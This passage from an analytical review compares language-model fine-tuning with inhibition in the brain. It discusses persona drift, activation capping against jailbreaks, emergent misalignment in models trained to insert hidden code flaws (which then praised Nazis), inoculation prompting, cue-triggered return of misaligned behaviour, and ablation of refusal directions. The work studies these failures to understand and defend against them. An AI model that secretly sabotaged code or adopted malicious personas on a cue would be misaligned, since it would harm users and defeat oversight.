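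To test whether the axis predates post-training, Lu and colleagues repeated the principal component analysis on the base version of Gemma and found nearly identical directions. Both versions read the same assistant-written text, so differences within that text alone could explain some of the agreement. A second, more convincing experiment took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. So the axis already had a related effect in the base models, where it made helpful human characters more likely. Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training later added other associations, such as being an AI.

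### Drift and activation capping

If post-training only selects a character, a conversation should be able to select another. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous response.

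Coding does not always keep a model in character. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long autonomous programming sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves, while others hardly drifted. The two results are compatible, because these sessions were much longer than 15 turns and the study measured behaviour rather than position on the axis.

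Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn, between 0.39 and 0.52. Which character the model adopts also matters. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift with *activation capping*. If $a$ is the activations at a layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is a chosen limit, the intervention replaces $a$ with:

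$$a - v \,\min(a \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for an activation's strength along the axis. With $\tau = 5$, an activation with a strength of 2 rises to 5, while one with a strength of 7 stays the same. The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of 912,000 earlier responses, roughly the Assistant's average, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

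Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. In one replayed conversation, the original Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised signs of distress and encouraged contact with other people. The 60% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layers and limit that did best on these same evaluations. The jailbreaks also worked by changing the model's character, so the figure may not apply to attacks that work differently.

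A cap of this kind is a control layer, but the researchers added it. It helped, which suggests that ordinary post-training had not built an equally effective one. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties the model only loosely to the Assistant.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The most distinctive prediction of character selection is that training on narrow data can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. On a set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

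Marks and colleagues argue that someone who sabotages a program without being asked is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, careless or sarcastic. In their explanation, training on the flawed code makes the model more likely to adopt any of these last three characters, and when it adopts a malicious one, it also expresses that character's other opinions.

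If a model's default responses came from a fixed filter over an unchanged base model, training on bad code might weaken the filter, and the model would then help with more harmful requests. But a weaker filter does not explain why the model gave malicious answers to harmless questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another result fits the filter explanation even less well. After fine-tuning on archaic names for birds, a model stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century. No safety filter had been holding back that answer. Training seems to have made the model answer like someone from the past, even on subjects other than birds.

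Evidence from inside the models supports both a change of character and a loss of restraint. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after such training. Features linked to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters became stronger, while features linked to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text associated with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests the characters came from pretraining, but the weaker safety features also fit a loss of restraint.

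### Inoculation prompting

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. The answers in the training data were identical, so a filter learned only from outputs should have changed as much as in the original experiment. Character selection predicts the difference because a helpful teacher's assistant would also write flawed code when asked for it. A filter that also depends on the request could learn this exception, but it would not explain the broad change in the original experiment.

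Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) turned this into a training method. They train the model on data that includes an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. For the dataset of flawed code, an instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect.

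The method also works on traits that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They explain that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In another experiment, they first taught a model an invented fact, that Alice writes in capitals. An instruction that depended on such a fact worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. These results support the idea that training examples act as evidence whose effect depends on context, but they are weaker evidence that training always updates a character.

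Prompts that resemble the training data may also bring back an inoculated trait. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* for inoculation and two other remedies, mixing ordinary chat data into the training data and training on ordinary chat data afterwards. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same questions with and without such a cue.

| Training | No cue | With a cue | Cue |
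|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | A request for teaching materials |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | An instruction to answer inside a Python template |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | Near 0% | 0.41% | The same template |

The size of the effect varies greatly. GPT-4o trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the questions with a teaching cue. But in several cases the unwanted character had come to depend on the prompt, so a test with ordinary questions would have missed it.

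Some of the cues are hard to reconcile with selection based on meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Given a distinctive formatting instruction from the training data, uninoculated models said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation instruction was restored. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to identify as Hitler at substantial rates. That instruction should have made an unexpected character less likely, so shared wording must have mattered as well as meaning. With a different inoculation instruction, only close paraphrases had this effect.

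*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that most strongly brought back an inoculated behaviour produced activations closer to those of the inoculation context. This similarity was a better predictor of how strongly a prompt brought the behaviour back than comparisons of the text were.

Inoculation can still be useful in practice. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement-learning setup. In that setup, the model learned from its own answers and from written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that each of these made conditional effects smaller, but neither eliminated them in every model.

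### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for, and describe two extreme pictures. In the *masked shoggoth* picture, named after an alien monster from horror fiction, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as a mask. In the *operating system* picture, the network is a neutral simulator, and only the simulated characters have goals. In an intermediate picture, post-training creates a *router*, a simple mechanism that switches between characters. The router might, for example, keep choosing whichever character holds the user's attention, although none of them has that aim.

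Outside the chat format, post-trained models often behave like base models, which is some evidence against the shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats with no chat markers, it continued the request as part of a data file. But another experiment is evidence against the strict operating-system picture, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a pleasant task and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model gave the two results roughly equal probability across many versions of the test.

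Heavy reinforcement learning could weaken the account further. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at superhuman level without any human examples, so training can create goal-directed behaviour with no character behind it. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training to create more chances for this to happen. They did not notice the account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

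The account also risks explaining every possible result. If models trained on insecure code had stayed well behaved, a supporter could have explained this by saying that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. The updating formula partly resolves this problem. If malicious characters are more likely than good ones to write such code, training on it must raise their odds relative to good characters, however rare they were at first. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change, but it predicts the size only if someone has estimated in advance how often each character would write the code.

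A similar problem affects what Marks and colleagues call complicating evidence. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, contradicted themselves within a few lines about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and obeyed harmful requests that were followed by meaningless strings of text. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures, which no plausible character would produce, to a network that portrays the Assistant imperfectly, as an author might write a character badly. That may be right, but if humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for this account and other behaviour counts as a faulty portrayal, behaviour alone can hardly refute it.

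*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests a more measurable question: how much of a post-trained model's behaviour can researchers work out by examining its base model? Persona selection predicts that they can work out a great deal. Evidence that the two models share representations is not enough to establish persona selection. For example, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes read emotions equally well from base and instruction-tuned models, and presents this as support for persona selection. But the same result would be likely if training had instead blocked or reweighted emotional responses.

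*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the account by fine-tuning models only on third-person stories about humans. The Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. The stories gave no direct evidence about how the Assistant behaves, so a version of the account in which the model learns about the Assistant only from the Assistant's own answers would not predict this. The result fits a broader version, in which the Assistant shares its representations with other characters and changes when they do.

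### Selection and suppression together

Lu and colleagues write that the axis "inhibits" spiritual characters in base models. They observed that adding the axis made spiritual completions rarer. Because probabilities must sum to one, making consultant completions more likely would have this effect even if the axis didn't suppress spiritual characters directly. It might also do that, but the share of each kind of completion doesn't show whether it does.

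Other uses of the word raise the same question. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, taken from early pretraining checkpoints, still steer the finished assistant. The study describes post-training as changing how strongly the traits are expressed, with suppression concentrated in DPO. That fits the OLMo 2 results, in which most of the fall in claims of an inner life came with DPO. Neither result implies a separate blocking mechanism. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found features that were almost inactive while a model wrote as the Assistant, but steering with them could still move it towards or away from roleplay. These features may also be inactive without being blocked.

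The evidence for an actual block is better in a few areas. Even the operating-system picture allows for a content filter on what the simulated characters write. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and report that such features often concern refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of instructions for making anthrax, even though the text had no chat format and no Assistant. A filter could explain this, but so could the Assistant's traits affecting everything the model writes, as they seem to have done with the coin flips.

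Refusal appears to depend on both mechanisms. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a jailbreak got Qwen to act as a broker who arranged insider trading. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought the activations back to the Assistant's range, and with that character restored, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the samples. But ablating the refusal direction stops most refusals while the assistant stays polite and well organised, so refusal can also disappear without a change of character.

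Success with one intervention doesn't rule out the other mechanism, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model plays the Assistant 90% of the time and a reckless character 10% of the time. The Assistant would answer a harmful request in 1% of cases and the reckless character in 80%, but a separate block turns nine out of ten of those answers into refusals.

| Condition | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
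| Usual mixture of characters, block active | 0.9% |
| Usual mixture of characters, block removed | 8.9% |
| Reckless character only, block active | 8% |
| Reckless character only, block removed | 80% |

Ablating the refusal direction and using a roleplay prompt each make harmful answers about nine or ten times as common, so neither result alone shows whether a block or the model's character normally prevents those answers. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can ablate the refusal direction and use the Assistant Axis to measure whether the character also changes.

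## Judging the comparison with inhibition in the brain

People often explain fine-tuning by comparing it to the brain. In one version, training adds a brake, like the control that the prefrontal cortex is supposed to have over impulses. In another, a second hemisphere oversees the first. Users who think safety training has made a model dull sometimes say its developer lobotomised it. These analogies imply different things about what happened to the responses the model no longer gives by default, and at least two of them conflict.

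### What each analogy would have to mean

The comparison with a frontal brake restates the suppression account in anatomical terms. It also requires the model to have a single component that blocks many unrelated responses, because the brain's brake is supposed to work on many kinds of response.

Rathi's blog post *RLHF is like the left/right brain split* (2023) describes RLHF as a smaller network on top of the language model that modifies its output, much as a rational half of the brain might restrain a creative half. Rathi doubts that the brain divides so neatly, and "It is a stupid analogy" is one of the conclusions he considers. He also misdescribes RLHF, which uses a second network, the reward model, only to score answers during training. The finished assistant is a single network. The analogy would need two systems that could each work alone, as the two hemispheres can to some extent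 after surgeons separate them. Fine-tuning does not supply a second system, because its adjustments to the weights could not run alone. The analogy would better fit a product that runs a separate filter over the assistant's output.

In a lobotomy, a surgeon cut connections between the prefrontal cortex and the rest of the brain. Comparing fine-tuning to a lobotomy implies the removal account, and the quick recovery of Sheikh's model counts against that account as a general description. The comparison also contradicts the brake analogy, because a lobotomy damages the region that is supposed to do the braking. If fine-tuning installs a frontal brake, then ablating the refusal direction afterwards is the closest equivalent to a lobotomy.

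### Whether the brain has a general brake

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain stops a response. Much of the evidence comes from the *stop-signal task*, in which people press a button whenever an arrow appears but must cancel the press if a stop cue follows. In 2004, Aron and colleagues argued that such stopping depends on one region, the right inferior frontal cortex. Anderson, Crespo-Garcia and Subbulakshmi extend the idea from actions to thoughts in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Inhibitory Control of Thought* (2024). They argue that the right lateral prefrontal cortex, which includes this region, supports a general stopping process that can act on movements, memories or emotions.

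Their evidence about thoughts comes mainly from the *Think/No-Think task*. People learn pairs of items until the first item brings the second to mind. They then see the first item for three seconds, in a green frame if they should recall its partner or a red frame if they should keep it out of mind. After 8 to 12 attempts to keep a partner out of mind, people often remember it less well than partners they neither recalled nor suppressed. This loss often appears even when the memory test uses a new cue, so it is not just a weaker link between the original two items.

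Anderson and colleagues review a study in which Apšvalka and colleagues scanned 24 people while they stopped movements and while they suppressed memories. The two tasks activated overlapping parts of the right prefrontal cortex. A classifier trained to recognise stopped movements from activity there could also detect when someone was suppressing a memory. The same prefrontal areas appeared to reduce activity in the motor cortex when people stopped a movement, and in the hippocampus, which supports memory, when they suppressed a memory. But other classifiers could tell the two tasks apart, so suppressing a memory also has features of its own.

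In *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus* (2010), Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues suspected that the stop-signal task does not separate stopping from noticing the stop cue. They showed 14 people a stream of left and right arrows, some followed by an up arrow, and varied only the instructions for the up arrows. People silently counted the up arrows in the first block, pressed a button in response to them in the second, and withheld a press in the third.

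The right inferior frontal gyrus responded to up arrows in all three blocks. It responded about as strongly when people had to press as when they had to withhold, although withholding was much harder (about 14 errors per person, against fewer than one for pressing). Hampshire and colleagues conclude that the region detects cues that matter for the current task, and that stopping is one use of this. Their view is close to Miller and Cohen's 2001 theory, in which the prefrontal cortex holds the current goal and strengthens the pathways that serve it, so rival responses lose the competition without a dedicated stopping process.

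A study of 14 people gives stronger evidence that the region does more than stop movements than it does that the region contains no stopping process. The objection about attention is also harder to apply to the Think/No-Think task, because a coloured frame appears in both conditions, although keeping a memory out may demand more attention than recalling it. Patients with damage that includes the right inferior frontal gyrus do worse on stopping tasks, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because a patient who failed to notice the stop cue would also do worse. It is therefore disputed whether the brain has a brake, and an argument that fine-tuning must work like one because the brain does depends on that premise.

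### Direct and competitive inhibition

*Development of directed global inhibition, competitive inhibition and behavioural inhibition* (Hendry, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2021) explains a distinction that Munakata and colleagues proposed between two kinds of inhibition in the brain. *Directed global inhibition* means stopping an action on demand, as when a parent says "Don't touch!" *Competitive inhibition* occurs when a person must produce a different response, such as pulling the one office door that does not open when pushed. Munakata and colleagues suggest that the two depend on different neural pathways.

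Hendry and colleagues tested two kinds of inhibition in 113 infants at 10 or 16 months. Some tasks required an infant to leave an attractive object alone, and others to reach toward a new place after getting used to reaching toward another. Skill at one kind of task had little association with skill at the other. However, at 10 months even tasks meant to measure the same kind of inhibition correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.35), so the measures may have been too noisy to reveal a link.

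The Think/No-Think task can involve either kind of inhibition. People told to use *direct suppression* stop the memory without thinking of anything else, while people told to use *thought substitution* recall something different. Anderson and colleagues report that direct suppression engages the right prefrontal cortex and lowers activity in the hippocampus, while thought substitution mainly engages the left side and doesn't lower hippocampal activity. Both strategies aim to keep the memory out of mind, so its absence alone wouldn't show which one a person used.

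He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes*, found more overlap between the two kinds of inhibition. They cite earlier work in which prefrontal damage impaired direct inhibition but largely spared competitive inhibition. In their own experiments, people ignored pictures or voices by blocking them directly, thinking of something else or taking a detached view. All three strategies engaged frontal and parietal control regions and lowered activity in the visual or auditory cortex. After about three seconds, activity declined in the control regions and fell further in the sensory areas. Disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation weakened this pattern and made people worse at ignoring things.

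He and colleagues conclude that direct and competitive inhibition share this mechanism. But they found a similar pattern when people closed their eyes or heard scrambled sound. The pattern may therefore reflect how little information the brain is processing, whatever the reason.

In a language model, the two kinds of inhibition can produce exactly the same output. A model gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

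$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose three endings to the dog story start with equal scores. Direct inhibition could subtract 2 from the score for the dog's death, which would lower its probability from 33% to about 6%. Competition could instead add 2 to the scores for the homecoming and the adoption. The death's score would stay the same, but its probability would again fall to about 6%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so no number of samples could distinguish inhibition from competition.

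Neuroscientists can also look for inhibition in the brain's activity and chemistry. Suppressing a memory can lower activity in the hippocampus below its level when people just look at a fixation point, and people with more GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, in the hippocampus tend to forget more of what they suppress. A language model has no resting activity and no separate class of inhibitory cells. The closest substitutes for these measurements are comparing its activations with the base model's and ablating the suspected inhibitory signal.

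By these tests, refusal and the default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to direct inhibition. The 11 kinds of refusal also share many features but have some of their own, much as stopping movements and stopping memories do in the brain. But a model that refuses writes a different answer rather than nothing, so refusal also fits the definition of competitive inhibition.

### Why extinction is not simply unlearning

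Research on conditioning offers a closer parallel to fine-tuning because it concerns lasting changes in behaviour. If a tone repeatedly precedes a mild shock, a rat learns to freeze when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, a process called *extinction*.

The simplest explanation is that the rat unlearns the connection. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning, each cue $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the weights of all the cues present add up to a prediction $\hat{y}$ of the shock. After each trial, the weight of every cue present changes by the same amount:

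$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \lambda\,(y - \hat{y})$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. If the tone is the only cue, extinction returns its weight to zero, which erases the association.

Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, explain why researchers widely reject this account. An extinguished fear can return in three ways:

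- *Spontaneous recovery*, when enough time passes after extinction.
- *Renewal*, when the animal leaves the surroundings in which extinction took place, for example by going back to where it first learned the fear.
- *Reinstatement*, when the animal receives a shock without the tone.

None of these pairs the tone with the shock again, so at least part of the original association must have survived.

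In *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) argue that the standard model predicts complete erasure only if one ignores the room. Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 and extinction takes place in a new room with a weight of 0. The two weights fall together, so the prediction reaches zero when the tone is at 0.5 and the room is at −0.5. Extinction in this example is half unlearning and half inhibition by the room, which has become a safety signal. Elsewhere, the tone's remaining 0.5 produces fear again, which is called renewal. They also suggest that safety signals fade with time. If the room's weight drifted from −0.5 to −0.2, a fear of 0.3 would return in the same room, which would be spontaneous recovery.

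Gershman and colleagues propose that the animal infers hidden causes of what it observes. One cause produces the tone with a shock, another produces the tone alone, and the animal learns a separate association for each. Its expectation of a shock is an average over the causes $k$, where $w_k$ is the prediction under each:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{observations})\, w_k$$

Character selection and implicit task inference involve the same kind of mixture. Extinction mostly adds a new, safe cause and leaves the old association intact.

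The theory also assumes that events close together in time tend to share a cause, and that the strength of this tendency is one divided by the time between them. If conditioning happened a day before extinction, then one day after extinction the safe cause has a 2 to 1 advantage from recency. After 30 days the advantage is only 31 to 30, so the animal becomes more likely to expect a shock again. Relapse is evidence against complete erasure, but it doesn't prove that a signal blocks fear, because the theory explains relapse without one.

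The context that matters can be as small as the background colour of a screen. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, trained seven pigeons to choose between pictures on touchscreens in a large arena. For extinction, they changed both the bird's location and the screen's background colour, then changed only one of them back. The background colour produced the strongest renewal when it had stayed on the screen with the pictures. They conclude that animals learn which cues act as context.

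### Relapse in fine-tuned models

One can compare extinction with fine-tuning by treating an early stage of training as conditioning and a later stage as extinction. Few fine-tuning experiments follow this design, but some are similar.

Renewal has the clearest counterpart in language models. Dubiński and colleagues followed training on insecure code with training on ordinary chats, but a cue from the original data still brought back a few misaligned answers. Šekrst found that removing the chat template had a larger effect on OLMo 2's claims to an inner life. Like the pigeons' background colour, the template is a small cue present throughout training.

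Paskewitz and colleagues note that renewal tends to be weaker when conditioning and extinction take place in the same surroundings. If the parallel holds, then to keep a behaviour from returning, a developer should train against it in the format where the model learned it, as well as in ordinary chat. An experiment could test this by varying only the format of the later training.

Sheikh's use of chat answers to restore a model's mathematical ability is a looser counterpart to reinstatement, since the model did not have to practise mathematics. However, chat answers are not equivalent to the shock in a conditioning experiment. Briefly retraining a model on a lost response repeats the original pairing, so it is more like relearning something faster the second time than like reinstatement.

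Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart in a model with fixed weights. Given the same prompt and settings, a saved model assigns the same probabilities a year later. It may behave differently after a long conversation or when the prompt contains a later date, but then the input has changed. The developer could also train it further, but that changes the weights.

The same difference matters for another finding about extinction. In rats and people, playing the tone once as a reminder, between ten minutes and an hour before extinction, makes the fear less likely to return. The delay alone could not produce such an effect in a model whose weights stay fixed between training steps.

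### Distracting words and withheld presses

Researchers also give language models the tests that psychologists use to measure inhibition in people. In the *Stroop task*, people name the colour a word is printed in, which is harder when the word is the name of another colour. In the *flanker task*, they respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours. In the *go/no-go task*, they press a button for one signal but not for another.

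*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on text versions of these and ten other tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the text version of the Stroop task, a written label replaced the ink colour. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. In the conflicting cases, models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time and people 4.2%.

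The table also shows results for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: rise in errors with conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | about 9 points |
| Flanker: rise in errors with conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | about 16 points |
| Go/no-go: responses to the no-go signal | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

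Across all the models, only the Stroop result differs reliably from the human one. Among the nine largest models, that difference is small enough to be due to chance, and none responded to any no-go signal.

These zeros do not show that large models have better inhibition than people. In go/no-go experiments, people must answer quickly, so they may begin to press before they have identified the signal. A language model receives the whole signal before it writes anything, and it has no movement to cancel and no deadline. In Hampshire and colleagues' experiment, the up arrow appeared 300 to 900 milliseconds after the first arrow, but a written prompt has no equivalent delay. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, so some of the differences may come from the changes to the tasks.

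Without timing, researchers also lose a measure of effort. People usually take longer to answer when a distracting word conflicts with the correct response. At a given text length, an ordinary language model does about the same amount of computation per token whether the choice is easy or hard. A reasoning model can write more before a difficult answer, but the length of its reasoning is not equivalent to the time a person takes to cancel a movement.

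de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found a larger flanker effect in six instruction-tuned models. The letters X and C called for one answer and B and V for another, and the model had to respond to the middle letter of a string. Accuracy was nearly perfect on strings such as XXCXX but only about 40% to 60% on strings such as BBCBB, compared with 93% to 96% for people.

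Poor inhibition is one possible explanation, but the models may also have had trouble identifying the centre letter, as De Langis and colleagues acknowledge. A model that always followed the outer letters would score zero on strings such as BBCBB, while one that guessed would score about 50%.

Neither study compares assistants with their own base models, so the results don't show what fine-tuning changed. Resisting a distracting word also differs from suppression imposed by training. In the Stroop task, the model has to choose between two answers on each trial, and the prompt contains both the distracting word and instructions that specify which answer to give. When training makes sad endings rare, the prompt contains neither a sad ending nor an instruction to avoid one, and the change carries over to later conversations. A model could therefore do badly on the Stroop task and still reliably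 refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

Ablating the refusal direction and repeating the go/no-go task could show whether refusal is connected to withholding responses in that task. If the direction is part of a general mechanism for withholding responses, the model should respond to more no-go signals. If only the model's refusals change, the direction is probably specific to refusing.

### How fine-tuned models handle repeated words

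In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) compared base models with fine-tuned models and with people. They studied *repetition priming*, the tendency to process a word more easily when it has appeared before. Fifteen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters classified nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. Ren and Wang measured how much the log-odds of the correct answer rose from the first appearance to the last.

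The increase was between 5.0 and 6.9 in all seven base models, which multiplied the odds of the correct answer by at least 148. The number of intervening words had no detectable effect. Priming was generally weaker in the eight fine-tuned models, and in five of them it clearly faded as the number of intervening words grew. In two fine-tuned models, repetition made the correct answer less likely than it had been at first.

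Forty people did the same task with ten of the nouns. Their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds to 539 by a noun's fourth appearance. The benefit faded with distance, as in most of the fine-tuned models, but repetition never worsened people's performance. A second experiment, on completing sentences, gave a similar pattern, although repetition helped every model. Fine-tuning therefore made the models more like people in how the benefit faded, but in some cases less like them because repetition worsened the models' performance.

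Ren and Wang describe the base models' processing as automatic and the fine-tuned models' as controlled. They suggest that a fine-tuned model still retrieves the earlier appearance of a word but filters it out before it affects the answer. To test this, they disabled the ten *attention heads* whose activity best predicted priming. Attention heads are the components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. In the base version of Llama 3, priming fell from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling random heads left it at 6.12. In the fine-tuned version, priming barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97.

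This is good evidence that the base model's priming depends on retrieving earlier appearances, but weaker evidence for a filter in the fine-tuned model. Attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted priming there, so the researchers had little basis for choosing the relevant heads. In the largest fine-tuned Qwen models, attention to earlier appearances was below chance, which suggests less retrieval, with or without more filtering.

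Much of the base models' priming also depended on the earlier answers in the prompt. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, average priming in the base models fell to 0.70, about 15% of the original effect. In the fine-tuned models, it fell to −2.36. Ren and Wang attribute the reversal to a conflict between the repeated word and the missing answer. But a model trained on complete conversations might also do badly because a history full of dots is unusual.

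Prompt format may also explain part of the difference, because only the fine-tuned models received prompts in a chat template. Ren and Wang do not identify the cause of the apparent filtering, but they mention a general tendency to avoid repetition as one possibility. They also cannot say which stage of post-training produced the filtering.

### Which correspondences hold

Taken one feature at a time, the comparison works best for context and worst for time and effort.

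| Feature | In people and other animals | In fine-tuned models | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tissue | Right prefrontal regions may control other areas, though researchers dispute whether stopping is their special role | One network produces both answers and refusals, although some directions affect refusal much more than other behaviour | Fails as anatomy |
| Time course | A stop cue can cancel a movement already under way, and sustained inhibition changes over several seconds | Text tests include no movement to cancel, and fixed weights do not change with time | Fails |
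| Effort | Conflict slows responses, and suppressing the same memory seems to need less control with practice | Computation per token is about the same for refusing and answering | Fails |
| Context dependence | An extinguished fear returns in other surroundings, and small cues can act as context | Chat templates and wording can determine whether a response appears | Holds |
| Relapse | Fear returns with a new context, an unpaired shock or the passage of time | A new context or brief training can restore a response, but time alone cannot | Holds partly |
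| Effects of damage | Frontal damage can impair stopping while sparing much competitive inhibition | Ablating one direction can stop most safety refusals, but researchers found no single component behind GPT-2's reduced toxicity | Holds partly |
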